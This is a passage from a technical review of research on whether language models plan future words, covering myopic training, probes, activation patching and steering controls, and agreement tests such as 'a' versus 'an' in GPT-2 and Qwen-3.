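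In a variation, Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros. The numbers were written backwards, so the zeros came after the digits and were trivial to predict. Longer padding improved the ordinary model, which reached 99% accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers padded to ten places. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% with five places to 5% with ten. The ordinary model seems to have done part of the multiplication while processing the zeros. Myopic training does not reward this, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer input also made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

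### How much preparation ordinary text needs

The researchers then trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights from scratch on web text, in sequences of 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Reads a frozen ordinary model's earlier activations | 3.26 |
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 and the local myopia bonus is 0.02. Access to the earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 94% of that benefit. So at this scale, most of the benefit that later positions get from earlier activations comes from features the model would have computed to predict the next token alone.

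But the gap is an average, so there could still be strong preparation in a few places. A gap of 0.12 could come from a slight disadvantage on every token or a disadvantage of 1.2 on one token in ten, perhaps the rhymes and closing brackets. Sequences of 64 tokens are also too short to show preparation over longer distances.

Wu and colleagues measured the gap in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. From the 70-million model upwards, the gap grew with the number of weights, though they plot this trend without giving exact figures. They had too little data to train the larger models from scratch, so they took models that had finished ordinary training and trained them further, with or without the later gradients. The measured gaps may be too small if some pre-caching survived from the original training, or too large if the change of method disrupted the models, so the trend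 is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

Informal experiments by janus and colleagues provide weak independent support for this. They trained four ordinary and four myopic models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights. Myopic training reduced performance only slightly in the smallest model and more as the models grew, but the researchers kept no figures to share and warned against treating this as strong evidence.

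### Direct, pre-cached and shared signals

The myopia gap describes a whole model on a whole dataset. To find out why a particular feature developed, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divide the gradient according to its route through one chosen activation:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}.$$

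The direct and pre-cached parts both pass through the activation, the first from the next token's loss and the second from later losses. The shared part doesn't pass through the activation. It exists because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at position 40, training there adjusts the weights to compute it, and those weights may then also compute it at position 10, where it has no use. Myopic training blocks pre-caching but doesn't prevent this sharing.

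To trace a feature's origin, the researchers train a model and fit a probe for the feature, which gives its direction $w$. Then they repeat the training with the same data in the same order. At each step they compare the activation $r_\theta$ with its final version $r_{\theta^*}$ along that direction,

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle w, r_\theta\rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*}\rangle\right)^2,$$

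and calculate how much each part of the update reduces the mismatch $R$. Adding this up over the whole run gives each part's contribution.

The first experiments used tasks with known solutions. In one, a model read ten random tokens and then had to repeat whichever token had most often followed an "A". Recording that the previous token was an "A" doesn't help the model predict the next random token, but a later layer needs that information to find the answer. Ordinary models got the first answer right at least 99% of the time, and myopic models did so 76% of the time. In a simpler task, the model only had to repeat the most common token. Myopic models scored 100% on this task, or 96% when they used separate weights for the first ten positions, because a single attention step could count the tokens.

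Next, they trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Such models are known to represent the whole board, including pieces that don't affect the next move. The researchers counted a square as useful if changing the colour of its piece would change which moves were legal. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part's contribution.

| Training signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
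|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The model learned the useless squares mainly through shared weights and to a lesser extent through pre-caching. Decoding a piece that would only matter ten moves later therefore doesn't show that the model was preparing for that move, because it had mostly learned to track such pieces at other points in the game. The experiment used a single training run, and the results varied considerably between stages of the game.

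Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny models on children's stories. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for the ordinary ones. This gap of 0.76 is six times the one in GPT-2, a much larger model, but gaps from different datasets and amounts of training are not comparable. Features for grammar came mostly from the direct signal, while a feature in the middle layers for how far the story had progressed came more from pre-caching.

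### Testing the case against planning in Gemma 2

It would cost too much to repeat the training of a large model, so for Google's Gemma 2 2B the researchers estimated the balance from the finished model. They removed one feature at a time at one position and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token $j$, a feature $w$ at position $i$ has the score

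$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}.$$

A high $Q$ means the feature mostly affects later tokens, as a pre-cached feature should. The scores of 14,565 features ranged from 0.002 to over 13,000, and many of the features at both extremes were related to computer code.

Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead and checked which features the maps relied on. If pre-caching explained this lookahead, the maps should have relied most on features with a high $Q$, but reliance on a feature correlated negatively with its $Q$ at every distance. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that lookahead comes from tokens at different positions needing similar features, not from implicit planning.

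The result supports the breadcrumbs explanation for what a linear probe finds in ordinary text, but it is much weaker evidence against planning. A planned word that shapes the words leading up to it has to affect the next prediction, which lowers its $Q$. Suppose that removing a feature for "accountant" changes the next prediction by 0.5, because "an" becomes less likely, and later predictions by 0.5. Its $Q$ is 1. Removing a feature for an open bracket might change the next prediction by 0.001 and later ones by 0.5, for a $Q$ of 500. By this measure, the bracket is the better example of preparation, even though only "accountant" meets the condition for backward planning.

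The researchers also measured later effects on existing passages, and only over the next ten tokens. Because the text was fixed, removing a feature could not change the words in between, so the score would not include any part of a plan that worked through those words. A correlation across thousands of features also describes the typical feature. If 50 of the 14,565 features took part in plans, they would make up 0.3% of the total and barely affect the correlation.

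General text may also contain little planning. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on a model's continuations of passages from a large mixed collection. Accuracy fell for tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing the most common tokens. They trained each probe on only 1,000 sequences, too few to learn much about rare words, so the probes may have missed some information. A fairer test of Rofin and colleagues' conclusion would use texts whose endings constrain the words before them, and would examine individual features instead of an average.

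The Gemma result also provides no evidence about the shared signal, because $Q$ compares only the other two signals. Shared weights explain much of why the Othello model represents useless squares, but nobody has shown that they explain lookahead in Gemma.

### Models with a known answer

Trimper and colleagues measured false positives by pairing place cells and grid cells from different rats, since those cells could not have coordinated. A myopically trained model could serve as a similar control in tests for planning. Researchers would train two copies of a network on the same data, one normally and one myopically, and run the whole test on both. Unlike a copy with random weights, the myopic copy has learned grammar, subjects and stock phrases, so it reproduces most of the correlations that might produce false positives.

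Suppose a test for planning is positive on 44 of 200 passages from the ordinary model and 30 of 200 from the myopic one. If the myopic model cannot be planning, the test's false-positive rate is 15%. The rate of positives for the ordinary model is 22%, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. These results would be weak evidence that the ordinary model plans.

It is hard to make sure that the myopic model isn't planning. It might plan when trained on rhyming verse, because guessing the rhyme early helps it predict the next word. The training data should therefore be designed so that guessing a later word early doesn't help predict the words before it. For example, each text could name a country, continue with ten random words and end with the country's capital. An ordinary model can look up the capital as soon as it reads the country, but training doesn't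 reward a myopic model for doing so.

Because positions share weights, the weights that produce the capital at the end of the text might still compute it earlier. To prevent that, researchers can combine myopic training with separate weights for the early positions, as Rofin and colleagues did in their simple tasks. The early weights then receive no training signal from the end of the text. A probe could still predict the capital from the early activations, because the probe itself can learn that France goes with Paris, so any test that counts this as planning has produced a false positive.

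A myopic model usually predicts text less well than an ordinary one, and its weaker features may produce fewer false positives, so the measured error rate could be too low. Comparing it with an ordinary model stopped earlier in training, at the same loss, would help separate the effect of myopic training from that of weaker prediction.

Researchers also need models known to store information for later use, so they can check whether their tests detect it. The model trained on sums of sines is one, since it would fail without the values it stores. A test that misses those values is too insensitive to show that a language model stores nothing. Setting $p$ to 0.01 makes the check harder, because the model then rarely uses what it has stored. Models explicitly trained to look ahead, like those in *Thinking into the Future* (2026), could provide further cases.

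However, the stored sines are not plans, because they don't represent a future output and don't affect the outputs in between. A test for backward planning should not classify them as plans, so researchers can use the same model to check whether a test detects stored information and whether it mistakes that information for planning.

### What a feature's origin leaves open

A feature that began as a breadcrumb can also become part of a plan. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a transformer learned to predict the behaviour of agents navigating a grid to reach goals. The data did not label the agents' subgoals, but linear probes could recover them, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers. Knowing where an agent is heading helps to predict its next step, so the direct training signal from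 that prediction could be enough to produce this feature. If the model then generates behaviour, the same feature could steer that behaviour towards a destination.

These methods are also expensive. Tracing a feature's origin takes two full training runs, and measuring a myopia gap requires training a myopic model, which performs worse, alongside an ordinary one. Few developers would pay to do this with a frontier model. Results from small models are a poor substitute if pre-caching increases with model size.

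### Whether reinforcement learning increases planning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training rewards the successful ones. The simplest version adjusts the weights along

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \nabla \log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward for the whole answer and $w_t$ is its $t$-th token. If an answer earns a high reward, every token in it becomes more probable, including early ones whose only merit is that they led somewhere good. Ordinary pretraining gives no such credit. But a model could earn the reward by learning reliable opening moves, without representing the ending in its activations.

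In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the original Gemma-2-2B with a version tuned to follow instructions. They looked for features that pointed to a later token and whose suppression changed both that token and the words before it. Among the short programming tasks that the tuned model solved, it planned in 13 and improvised in 11. The original model solved all 11 tasks where the tuned model improvised, but only seven of the 13 where it planned. In several of the failures, the original model also planned, but towards the wrong token. In one case, suppressing the features for a mistaken minus sign made it write the correct formula.

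Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The original model failed six of the 24 tasks, all of them planning tasks. If the failures had fallen at random, this would have happened only about 1% of the time, so the difference between planning tasks and the others is probably real. But the planning tasks may just have been harder. The researchers also kept only tasks that the tuned model could solve, which favored that model in the comparison. Nor does the comparison separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other kinds of tuning.

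In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with seven billion weights on 12 kinds of reasoning task. In one, the model counted how often a digit appeared in a sequence and decided whether the total was odd or even. Until the model had counted the last digit, a probe of its activations predicted the answer no better than chance. Immediately afterwards, the probability of the right answer rose to 0.97. A larger general-purpose model, Qwen3-32B, showed almost the same pattern. Reinforcement learning had not taught the smaller model to work out the answer in advance, although the model might still have planned the counting procedure.

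The trained model's upcoming tokens were easier to predict than Qwen3-32B's, especially in highly structured tasks. Xu and colleagues regard the trained model as an upper bound on planning ability for these tasks. But its reasoning was also much shorter and more regular, which would make its tokens easier for any probe to predict, and the two models differ in size and generation as well as in training.

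*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows mathematically that a common form of reinforcement learning steadily reduces the variety of a model's outputs, even after the model solves every training problem. If a model starts and continues most answers in the same way, its later words become easier to decode from early activations, whether or not it plans them. Any baseline that predicts from the text therefore has to be trained on outputs from the model after reinforcement learning, not from the model before it.

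Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new strategies or makes existing ones more frequent. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) studies this by training a transformer from scratch on simple rewriting steps and then rewarding it for reaching a goal, so that every strategy it uses is identifiable. Researchers could use the same design to study planning. They could train one copy of a starting model with rewards and another copy to imitate successful answers, then intervene on the early activations of both. If only the rewarded copy used those activations to steer its words towards a later goal, the reward would be the likely cause.

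## Intervening to see whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can find a later word in a model's activations even if the model would have written the same text without that information. To check, researchers change the activation, leave the text alone and let the model continue. For future words, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose pairs of prompts that lead to different later words, such as one story in which the model introduces a fox and another in which it introduces an owl.
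2. Choose the layer and position to change, using prompts that won't appear in the final test.
3. Run the fox prompt, but replace the chosen activation with the one from the owl prompt (patching) or add a vector that represents owls (steering).
4. Let the model write the rest of the story.
5. Count the stories that now contain an owl, and count separately those that switched to some other animal.

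Almost any large enough change to the activations will alter the text. If a patch meant to change "fox" to "owl" produces "bear" instead, it has disturbed the model without transferring the information about "owl".

### Probing prompts for the response to come

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict six properties of a model's response from its activations on the prompt, before the model had written anything. In every task, the prompt itself could contain some information about the property being predicted.

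| Property of the response | Task | What the prompt could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | General questions and instructions | Some requests need longer answers |
| Number of reasoning steps | Maths problems | Harder problems take more steps |
| Animal introduced | Continuing a children's story | The setting makes some animals more likely |
| Final multiple-choice answer | Explaining first, then answering | One option fits the question best |
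| Whether the final answer is correct | Medical and science questions | Some questions are harder |
| Whether the model's verdict on a statement is true | Discussing the statement, then agreeing or disagreeing | Some falsehoods are more believable |

The probes beat random guessing on all four classification tasks, in base models and in models tuned to follow instructions. In the tuned models, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones. Small probes worked well, and probes trained on one dataset still worked on another, though less accurately. Within a model family, the probes did better on larger models. They predicted length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it before answering.

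Dong and colleagues define response planning as the success of such probes and call their results strong evidence that models plan part of a response as soon as they have processed the prompt. They leave open whether the representations the probes find influence the model's output, and call this a primary challenge for future work.

The transfer between datasets makes it unlikely that the probes had memorised quirks of one collection. But the probes could also transfer by detecting hard questions, which lead to wrong answers in any dataset, and a model that gets a medical question wrong presumably did not plan to. The researchers also argue that the properties become readable only after several layers, which points to learned computation and not simple correlation, but a good summary of the prompt would also take several layers to compute.

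As the model wrote its response, the probes' accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that models first outline a response, then concentrate on the next few words, and finally return to the overall plan. However, they trained the probes on the prompt and then used them throughout the response, so the dip may only mean that the same information takes a different form in the middle.

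### Swapping the animals

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal task using the first sentences of 1,000 simple children's stories from the TinyStories collection as prompts, and had the models always output their most probable token. They kept the prompts that produced one of the four most common animals, usually at least 600, and trained the probes on 60% of them.

A probe's F1 score is high only if the probe finds most appearances of an animal and is usually right when it names that animal. The probes on Llama-3-8B scored 0.6 to 0.7, close to the original result. Those on two of the Qwen-3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, scored near 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

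They then patched every layer at the last token with activations from a randomly chosen second prompt that had led to a different animal. This guaranteed that the continuation would begin with the same token as the second prompt's continuation. Any later position that attended to the patched one would also receive information from the second prompt.

The researchers replaced all the activations at that position, so they didn't need to know which layer or direction represented the animal. In every model, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the second prompt's animal, and fewer than 30% changed animal at all. The patch worked better in Llama-3-8B than in the Qwen models.

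Some of the successful switches may have been luck. If 27% of the stories change to one of the other three common animals at random, 9% of all the stories will match the second prompt by chance. The new first token could also cause some switches by itself, since a sentence that begins with "Suddenly" may suit a different animal from one that begins with "As". To measure this, researchers could force the model to start with that token but leave the activations unchanged.

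### What the model can still read

With about 600 pairs, chance variation could not have hidden a high success rate. But the model could still attend to the original opening of the story, which weakens the null result. The last token may have held only one of several copies of the information, or it may have influenced the choice without outweighing the opening sentence.

Patching every position would transfer the animal, but it would amount to swapping the prompts. Patching only the instruction and anything after it would be more informative. The request for a new animal comes after the opening sentence, and the model computes each position's activations only from that position and earlier ones, so the activations within the opening sentence can't contain a choice made in response to the request. If the model chose the animal before it began to write, the choice has to be stored at the later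 positions. Researchers could replace the instruction's activations token by token because its wording is identical in both prompts.

If the fox still appeared after this larger patch, the model probably chose it while writing. If an owl appeared instead, that alone would not show planning, because activations in the instruction may also contain a summary of the story so far. Moving a summary of a forest at night into a story about a farm could produce an owl even if the model had not chosen one in advance. Using pairs of stories with the same setting but different animals would reduce this problem.

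Always taking the most probable token can also hide a partial effect. A patch might raise the probability of an owl from 10% to 40%, but the model would still write about a fox if that remained more likely. Sampling many continuations from each patched prompt would reveal the shift.

The test also needs a case where the patch should work. Researchers could write prompts whose last word names the animal to include, then patch that position. If the animal in the model's output didn't change, the method would be too weak for its failures elsewhere to be strong evidence.

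### Controls for an intervention

If adding an owl vector to a model's activations makes owls more common in its output, researchers still need to know whether a different change of the same size would have done as well. In other experiments, Hanna and Ameisen amplified features for an expected noun and, for comparison, an equal number of randomly chosen active features. Amplifying the random features did not improve the models' performance. However, amplifying the same number of features doesn't guarantee an equally large change, so it is safer to match the length of the added vector.

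A random direction is also a weak control, because it will barely overlap with anything the model uses. In a space with 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03, where 1 means they point the same way. A more demanding control is the difference between the activations of two unrelated prompts, scaled to the same length as the owl vector.

A wrong-target condition tests whether the effect is specific to owls. The researchers patch activations from a rabbit prompt into the fox prompt and count how often an owl appears. If owls appear in 12% of stories after an owl patch and 10% after a rabbit patch, the owl-specific effect is only two percentage points.

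The text also has to stay coherent. Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards particular words in the middle of simple stories by multiplying the relevant features by three, five or seven. When they steered too hard, some models forced the word into sentences where it made no sense, or wrote only that word. Checking only whether the word appeared would count these as successes, so the researchers had Claude judge whether the text made sense up to the target word. They compared 100 of its judgements with their own and found 80% agreement. Most of the disagreements were over incoherent text that Claude had accepted, a bias that will make steering seem to work more often than it does.

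Researchers often try many layers and strengths before they find a combination that works. In their experiments with rhyme, for instance, Hanna and Ameisen found the steering strengths by manual search. Suppose researchers test 32 layers at five strengths on 50 prompt pairs, and every combination has a true success rate of 5%. If the results are independent, there is about an 85% chance that at least one combination will succeed on seven or more pairs, a measured rate of at least 14%. Researchers should therefore choose the layer and strength on one set of pairs and report the success rate on another.

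Finally, the margin of error should depend on the number of prompt pairs, not the number of continuations. Suppose a team samples 20 continuations from each of 30 pairs, and three pairs switch every time while the rest never do, for a success rate of 10%. Treating the 600 continuations as independent gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 12%. Resampling whole pairs with replacement gives an interval from zero to more than 20%. If several pairs share a prompt, the resampling should keep those pairs together.

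### Effects through a pathway the model doesn't use

An intervention can pass all of these controls and still mislead. Patching a whole activation inserts a vector that the model computed in another run. Patching along a single direction produces a mixture of two runs. If $v$ is a vector of length one, a patch from text $A$ into text $B$ gives

$$a_B' = a_B + (v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the danger with a tiny network. It takes a number $x$, computes the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals $x$. The first value has no effect on the output. The second could have an effect but is always zero, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

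Now suppose we patch a run with $x = 1$ using values from a run with $x = 5$, along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The first value differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each of the first two values. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$. The network now behaves as if its input had been 5, although the third value, which normally carries the input, is still 1.

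They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences that named two people, such as Mary and John, and stopped just before naming the person John was giving something to. The correct next word was "Mary". They looked for a direction that encoded which of the two names came first. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They applied it to the hidden units of a feedforward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and to the residual stream, the main vector that passes from layer to layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, and how often it flipped the answer.

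| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the feedforward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the main name-copying components can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

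The feedforward layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space have no effect on the output. The trained direction depended heavily on those dimensions, like the first value in the tiny network. Patching the whole layer did not reduce the model's preference for the correct name. The researchers had tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so ordinary held-out data would not have exposed the problem.

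Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all earlier computation at a position must pass through to reach later layers, and checking more than the final output. To test a supposed owl direction, researchers could patch the whole component as well as the direction, then patch the direction again after removing any part of it that later layers can't read. The animal-story experiment avoided this problem because it replaced whole activations.

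Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. They argue that, by this test, even the third hidden value in the tiny network would count as an illusion, although everyone agrees that it carries the signal. After they remove the disconnected part of that direction, the patch changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of from 1 to 5.

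This counterexample depends on scale, because the patching formula requires a direction of length one and the remaining part of the direction has a length of only about 0.45. Rescaling that part to length one makes the patch give 5 again. But the same correction lets the supposedly illusory direction pass the test, because a network with a single output has only one direction connected to that output. So we can't tell from this tiny network whether the test is reliable in a real model.

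Wu, Geiger and colleagues make a stronger objection to the results from GPT-2. They consider flipping 4% of answers a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that the log-odds can fall by half when a probability moves only from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same answer, so one that consistently shifts the log-odds by half is important even if it can't flip the answer alone. For future words, it makes sense to report both the share of answers flipped and the change in log-odds.

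The dispute is partly about what counts as a correct explanation, and Makelov and colleagues concede that there is no settled definition. They also concede that the feedforward layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they think this unlikely because it would have to happen in most feedforward layers that lie between two communicating components. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to steer a model, but a claim about planning concerns what the model does when nobody intervenes. A direction that affects the output only after a patch has combined activations from two runs is poor evidence for such a claim.

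### When the intervention learns the task

Some interventions use a trained map that converts an activation into new variables, one of which is supposed to represent, for example, the planned animal. Researchers swap that variable between two runs and convert the result back into an activation. They train the map so that the swaps produce the outputs they expect, so a sufficiently flexible map can learn to produce those outputs even if the model itself doesn't use such a variable.

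Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map's complexity, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task it solves. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, including that no layer loses information about the input. In an experiment on the task with two names, they used a neural network as the map. They found perfect matches to the proposed algorithm even in untrained networks, and near-perfect matches at every stage of a model's training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

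The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on some names and tested it on others, it failed. Planning researchers could likewise train a map on foxes and owls and test it on rabbits and bears.

Limiting the map to linear operations also helps. The linear maps followed the model's real performance more closely, though they sometimes exceeded it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation of a causal variable. But *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps found spurious pathways, including one through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing a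 map and recommend deciding case by case. A direction taken from a probe, or from the average difference between owl and fox prompts, is less prone to this problem because nobody has trained it to change the output.

### Effects hidden by redundancy

An intervention can also miss a representation that the model uses. Suppose a model stores "owl" at two positions and writes about an owl if it finds the word at either. Erasing either copy alone changes nothing, so testing one position at a time would suggest that neither matters, while erasing both would reveal the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as a major obstacle for causal methods.

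When researchers disable part of a language model, later parts that usually contribute little may compensate, which is called the hydra effect. GPT-2 has backup components of this kind for the task with two names.

Even without spare copies, a signal can be spread across several components, so that patching only one or two of them has much less effect than patching them all. An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. Wu, Geiger and colleagues trained directions on the attention heads of one GPT-2 layer to record which name came first. Patching the layer's combined attention output produced the expected answer about 48% of the time. Patching any single head never produced it, and patching the two most important heads together did so less than 20% of the time.

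The obvious response is to intervene on several places at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten positions give 45 pairs and 1,023 possible sets. Larger patches are also more likely to disturb the model in unrelated ways, so the wrong-target and coherence controls matter more. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions, because several incompatible explanations may fit the results of simple interventions equally well.

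Redundancy can also be used to explain away any failed patch, since there might have been another copy somewhere. Researchers who propose that a model has a plan should therefore say in advance where it could be stored and what result would count against it. In the animal stories, patching the whole instruction and everything after it would replace every copy of a choice made before the model started writing. If the original animal still appeared in most stories, even though the patch worked on prompts that named the animal at the end, hidden copies would no longer be a convincing explanation.

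## Testing whether a future word shapes the words before it

Researchers can test forward planning by counting how often a target word appears. Backward planning is harder to test in free text such as the animal stories, because it is rarely clear which earlier words a plan should have changed.

Grammatical agreement avoids the problem because a later word determines the form of an earlier one, as in "an accountant" and "a therapist". A model that outputs "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" has either computed something about the noun in advance or learned that this kind of text tends to continue with "an".

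### Getting the article right without the noun

Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, studied the prompt "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", preceded by a similar sentence about a pear. GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. When the prompt had a lemon tree instead, the model preferred "a". They then ran the lemon prompt and set one neuron at a time to its value from the apple prompt. Changing a single neuron in layer 31 recovered half of the difference between the two prompts in the model's preference for "an" over "a".

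That neuron promotes "an", but the experiment doesn't show what activates it. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) found attention heads that respond to a particular context and activate a neuron that predicts one token. One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". A similar head could respond to "apple tree" and activate the neuron for "an", even if the model had not yet represented "apple" as an upcoming word. To show backward planning, researchers therefore have to find the representation of the upcoming noun, change it and see whether the article changes.

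Researchers also need to score "a" and "an" separately, because a model that is unsure of the noun does well by guessing "a". In a sample of about 10 million tokens, "an" occurred 12,000 times, but GPT-2 Large made it the top prediction only 1,500 times.

Psychologists have used the same contrast to test whether readers predict words. In 2005, DeLong and colleagues reported that readers' brains responded more strongly to an article that didn't fit the expected noun, such as "an" when the expected phrase was "a kite". *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 334 people in nine laboratories. The difference in response between a completely unexpected noun and a fully expected one was 2.22 microvolts. For articles, it was 0.29 microvolts (95% interval −0.08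 to 0.67). The dispute continues, and a 2026 review, *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, cites criticisms of the replication's methods.

Nieuwland and colleagues also point out that "an" doesn't rule out the word "kite", because the sentence could continue with "an old kite". Similarly, a language model that writes "a" in the sentence about financial records may have failed to plan, or it may be about to write "bookkeeper".

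### Agreement in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested agreement in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In each of their three tasks, the prompt makes a content word likely, and an earlier word has to agree with it.

| Task | Example | Prompts | Recall of the harder form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is **an** accountant | 458 (353 need "a", 105 need "an") | Zero for "an" at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising to above 0.8 at 14B |
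| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there **is** 1 | 360 | Very low for "is" at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es **el** pulpo | 411 (223 need "el", 188 need "la") | Improves with size for "la" but never exceeds 0.6 |

Recall for a form is the share of prompts requiring that form where the model chose it. A model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77% of the article prompts but have zero recall of "an".

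The small models could do the arithmetic despite their trouble with "is". When the researchers supplied the verb, even the wrong one, these models still gave the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". The 14-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one were much less accurate after a wrong verb. After "is", they tended to write "1" whatever the correct answer was. So in larger models the verb can also determine the number, which matters for any experiment that changes the verb.

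To test whether the noun influenced the article, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features of the expected noun at the last word of the prompt. A feature qualified if it raised the probability of that noun (or its first token), or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly. Deleting these features on prompts the model answered correctly made "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold on prompts the model got wrong made "an" much more likely. The amplification worked even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which had far fewer active noun features on the prompts they got wrong than on those they got right. This difference may be why they failed.

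Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help, but deleting them occasionally did harm. The improvement from amplifying the noun's features is therefore stronger evidence than the damage from deleting them.

Neither intervention had much effect on prompts that required "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the noun's features matter mainly when the model has to overcome its preference for the more common "a". If so, a model could represent "therapist" early without this affecting its choice of article, and we can learn little about planning from correct uses of "a".

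The features for "accountant" might also favour "an" just because the two words often occur together, which could make the direction that represents "accountant" resemble the one that makes the model output "an". To test this, the researchers changed the noun's features while holding all the model's other features fixed, which blocks any effect that passes through an intermediate feature. Deleting the noun's features then did less harm, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped. Much of the normal effect therefore seems to pass through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

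The Spanish task mostly failed. Changing the noun's features had little effect, apparently because few such features were active. Some of the active ones responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is weaker in languages other than English and Chinese.

They therefore tried Chinese, where a counted noun needs a measure word that depends on the noun, much as English speakers say "a loaf of bread". They wrote ten sentences requiring ten different measure words, then suppressed one noun's features and activated another's. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the most successful. This is a better test than deletion because it should produce a particular new word. But all the swaps use the same ten sentences, and only about half of the effect remained when indirect effects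 were blocked. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a noun's features may promote them directly.

### Whether "an accountant" is a single unit

A sceptic could object that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. When a model writes the first token of "antagonist", it presumably already represents the whole word, but few people would call that planning.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan when they write "there is 1 dog left", where the model is much less likely to have stored "is 1" as a unit. The small models' mistakes partly support this reply. If "is 1" were stored as a unit, a model that could produce the "1" should also get the "is" right, but these models wrote "are 1".

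The reply addresses stored phrases, but a model might still choose the verb before working out the number. It only needs to know whether the answer is singular, so it could learn to use "is" when the two numbers in the sentence differ by one, then work out the "1" afterwards. The intervention results are evidence against this, because features for "1" activated features for "is", and changing the "1" features affected the verb. But in this task the answer is singular exactly when it is "1", so a feature that seems to represent the number might instead represent the grammatical category.

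These experiments give good evidence that a representation of the noun or number can affect the word immediately before it. This is backward planning over the shortest possible distance, with only two forms to choose from. Planning over several words was much rarer. The researchers used features they had found in poems to steer models towards particular words in simple stories. The models sometimes wrote a suitable lead-in, such as "had a recurring dream" when steered towards "dream". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

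### Changing the answer to a question

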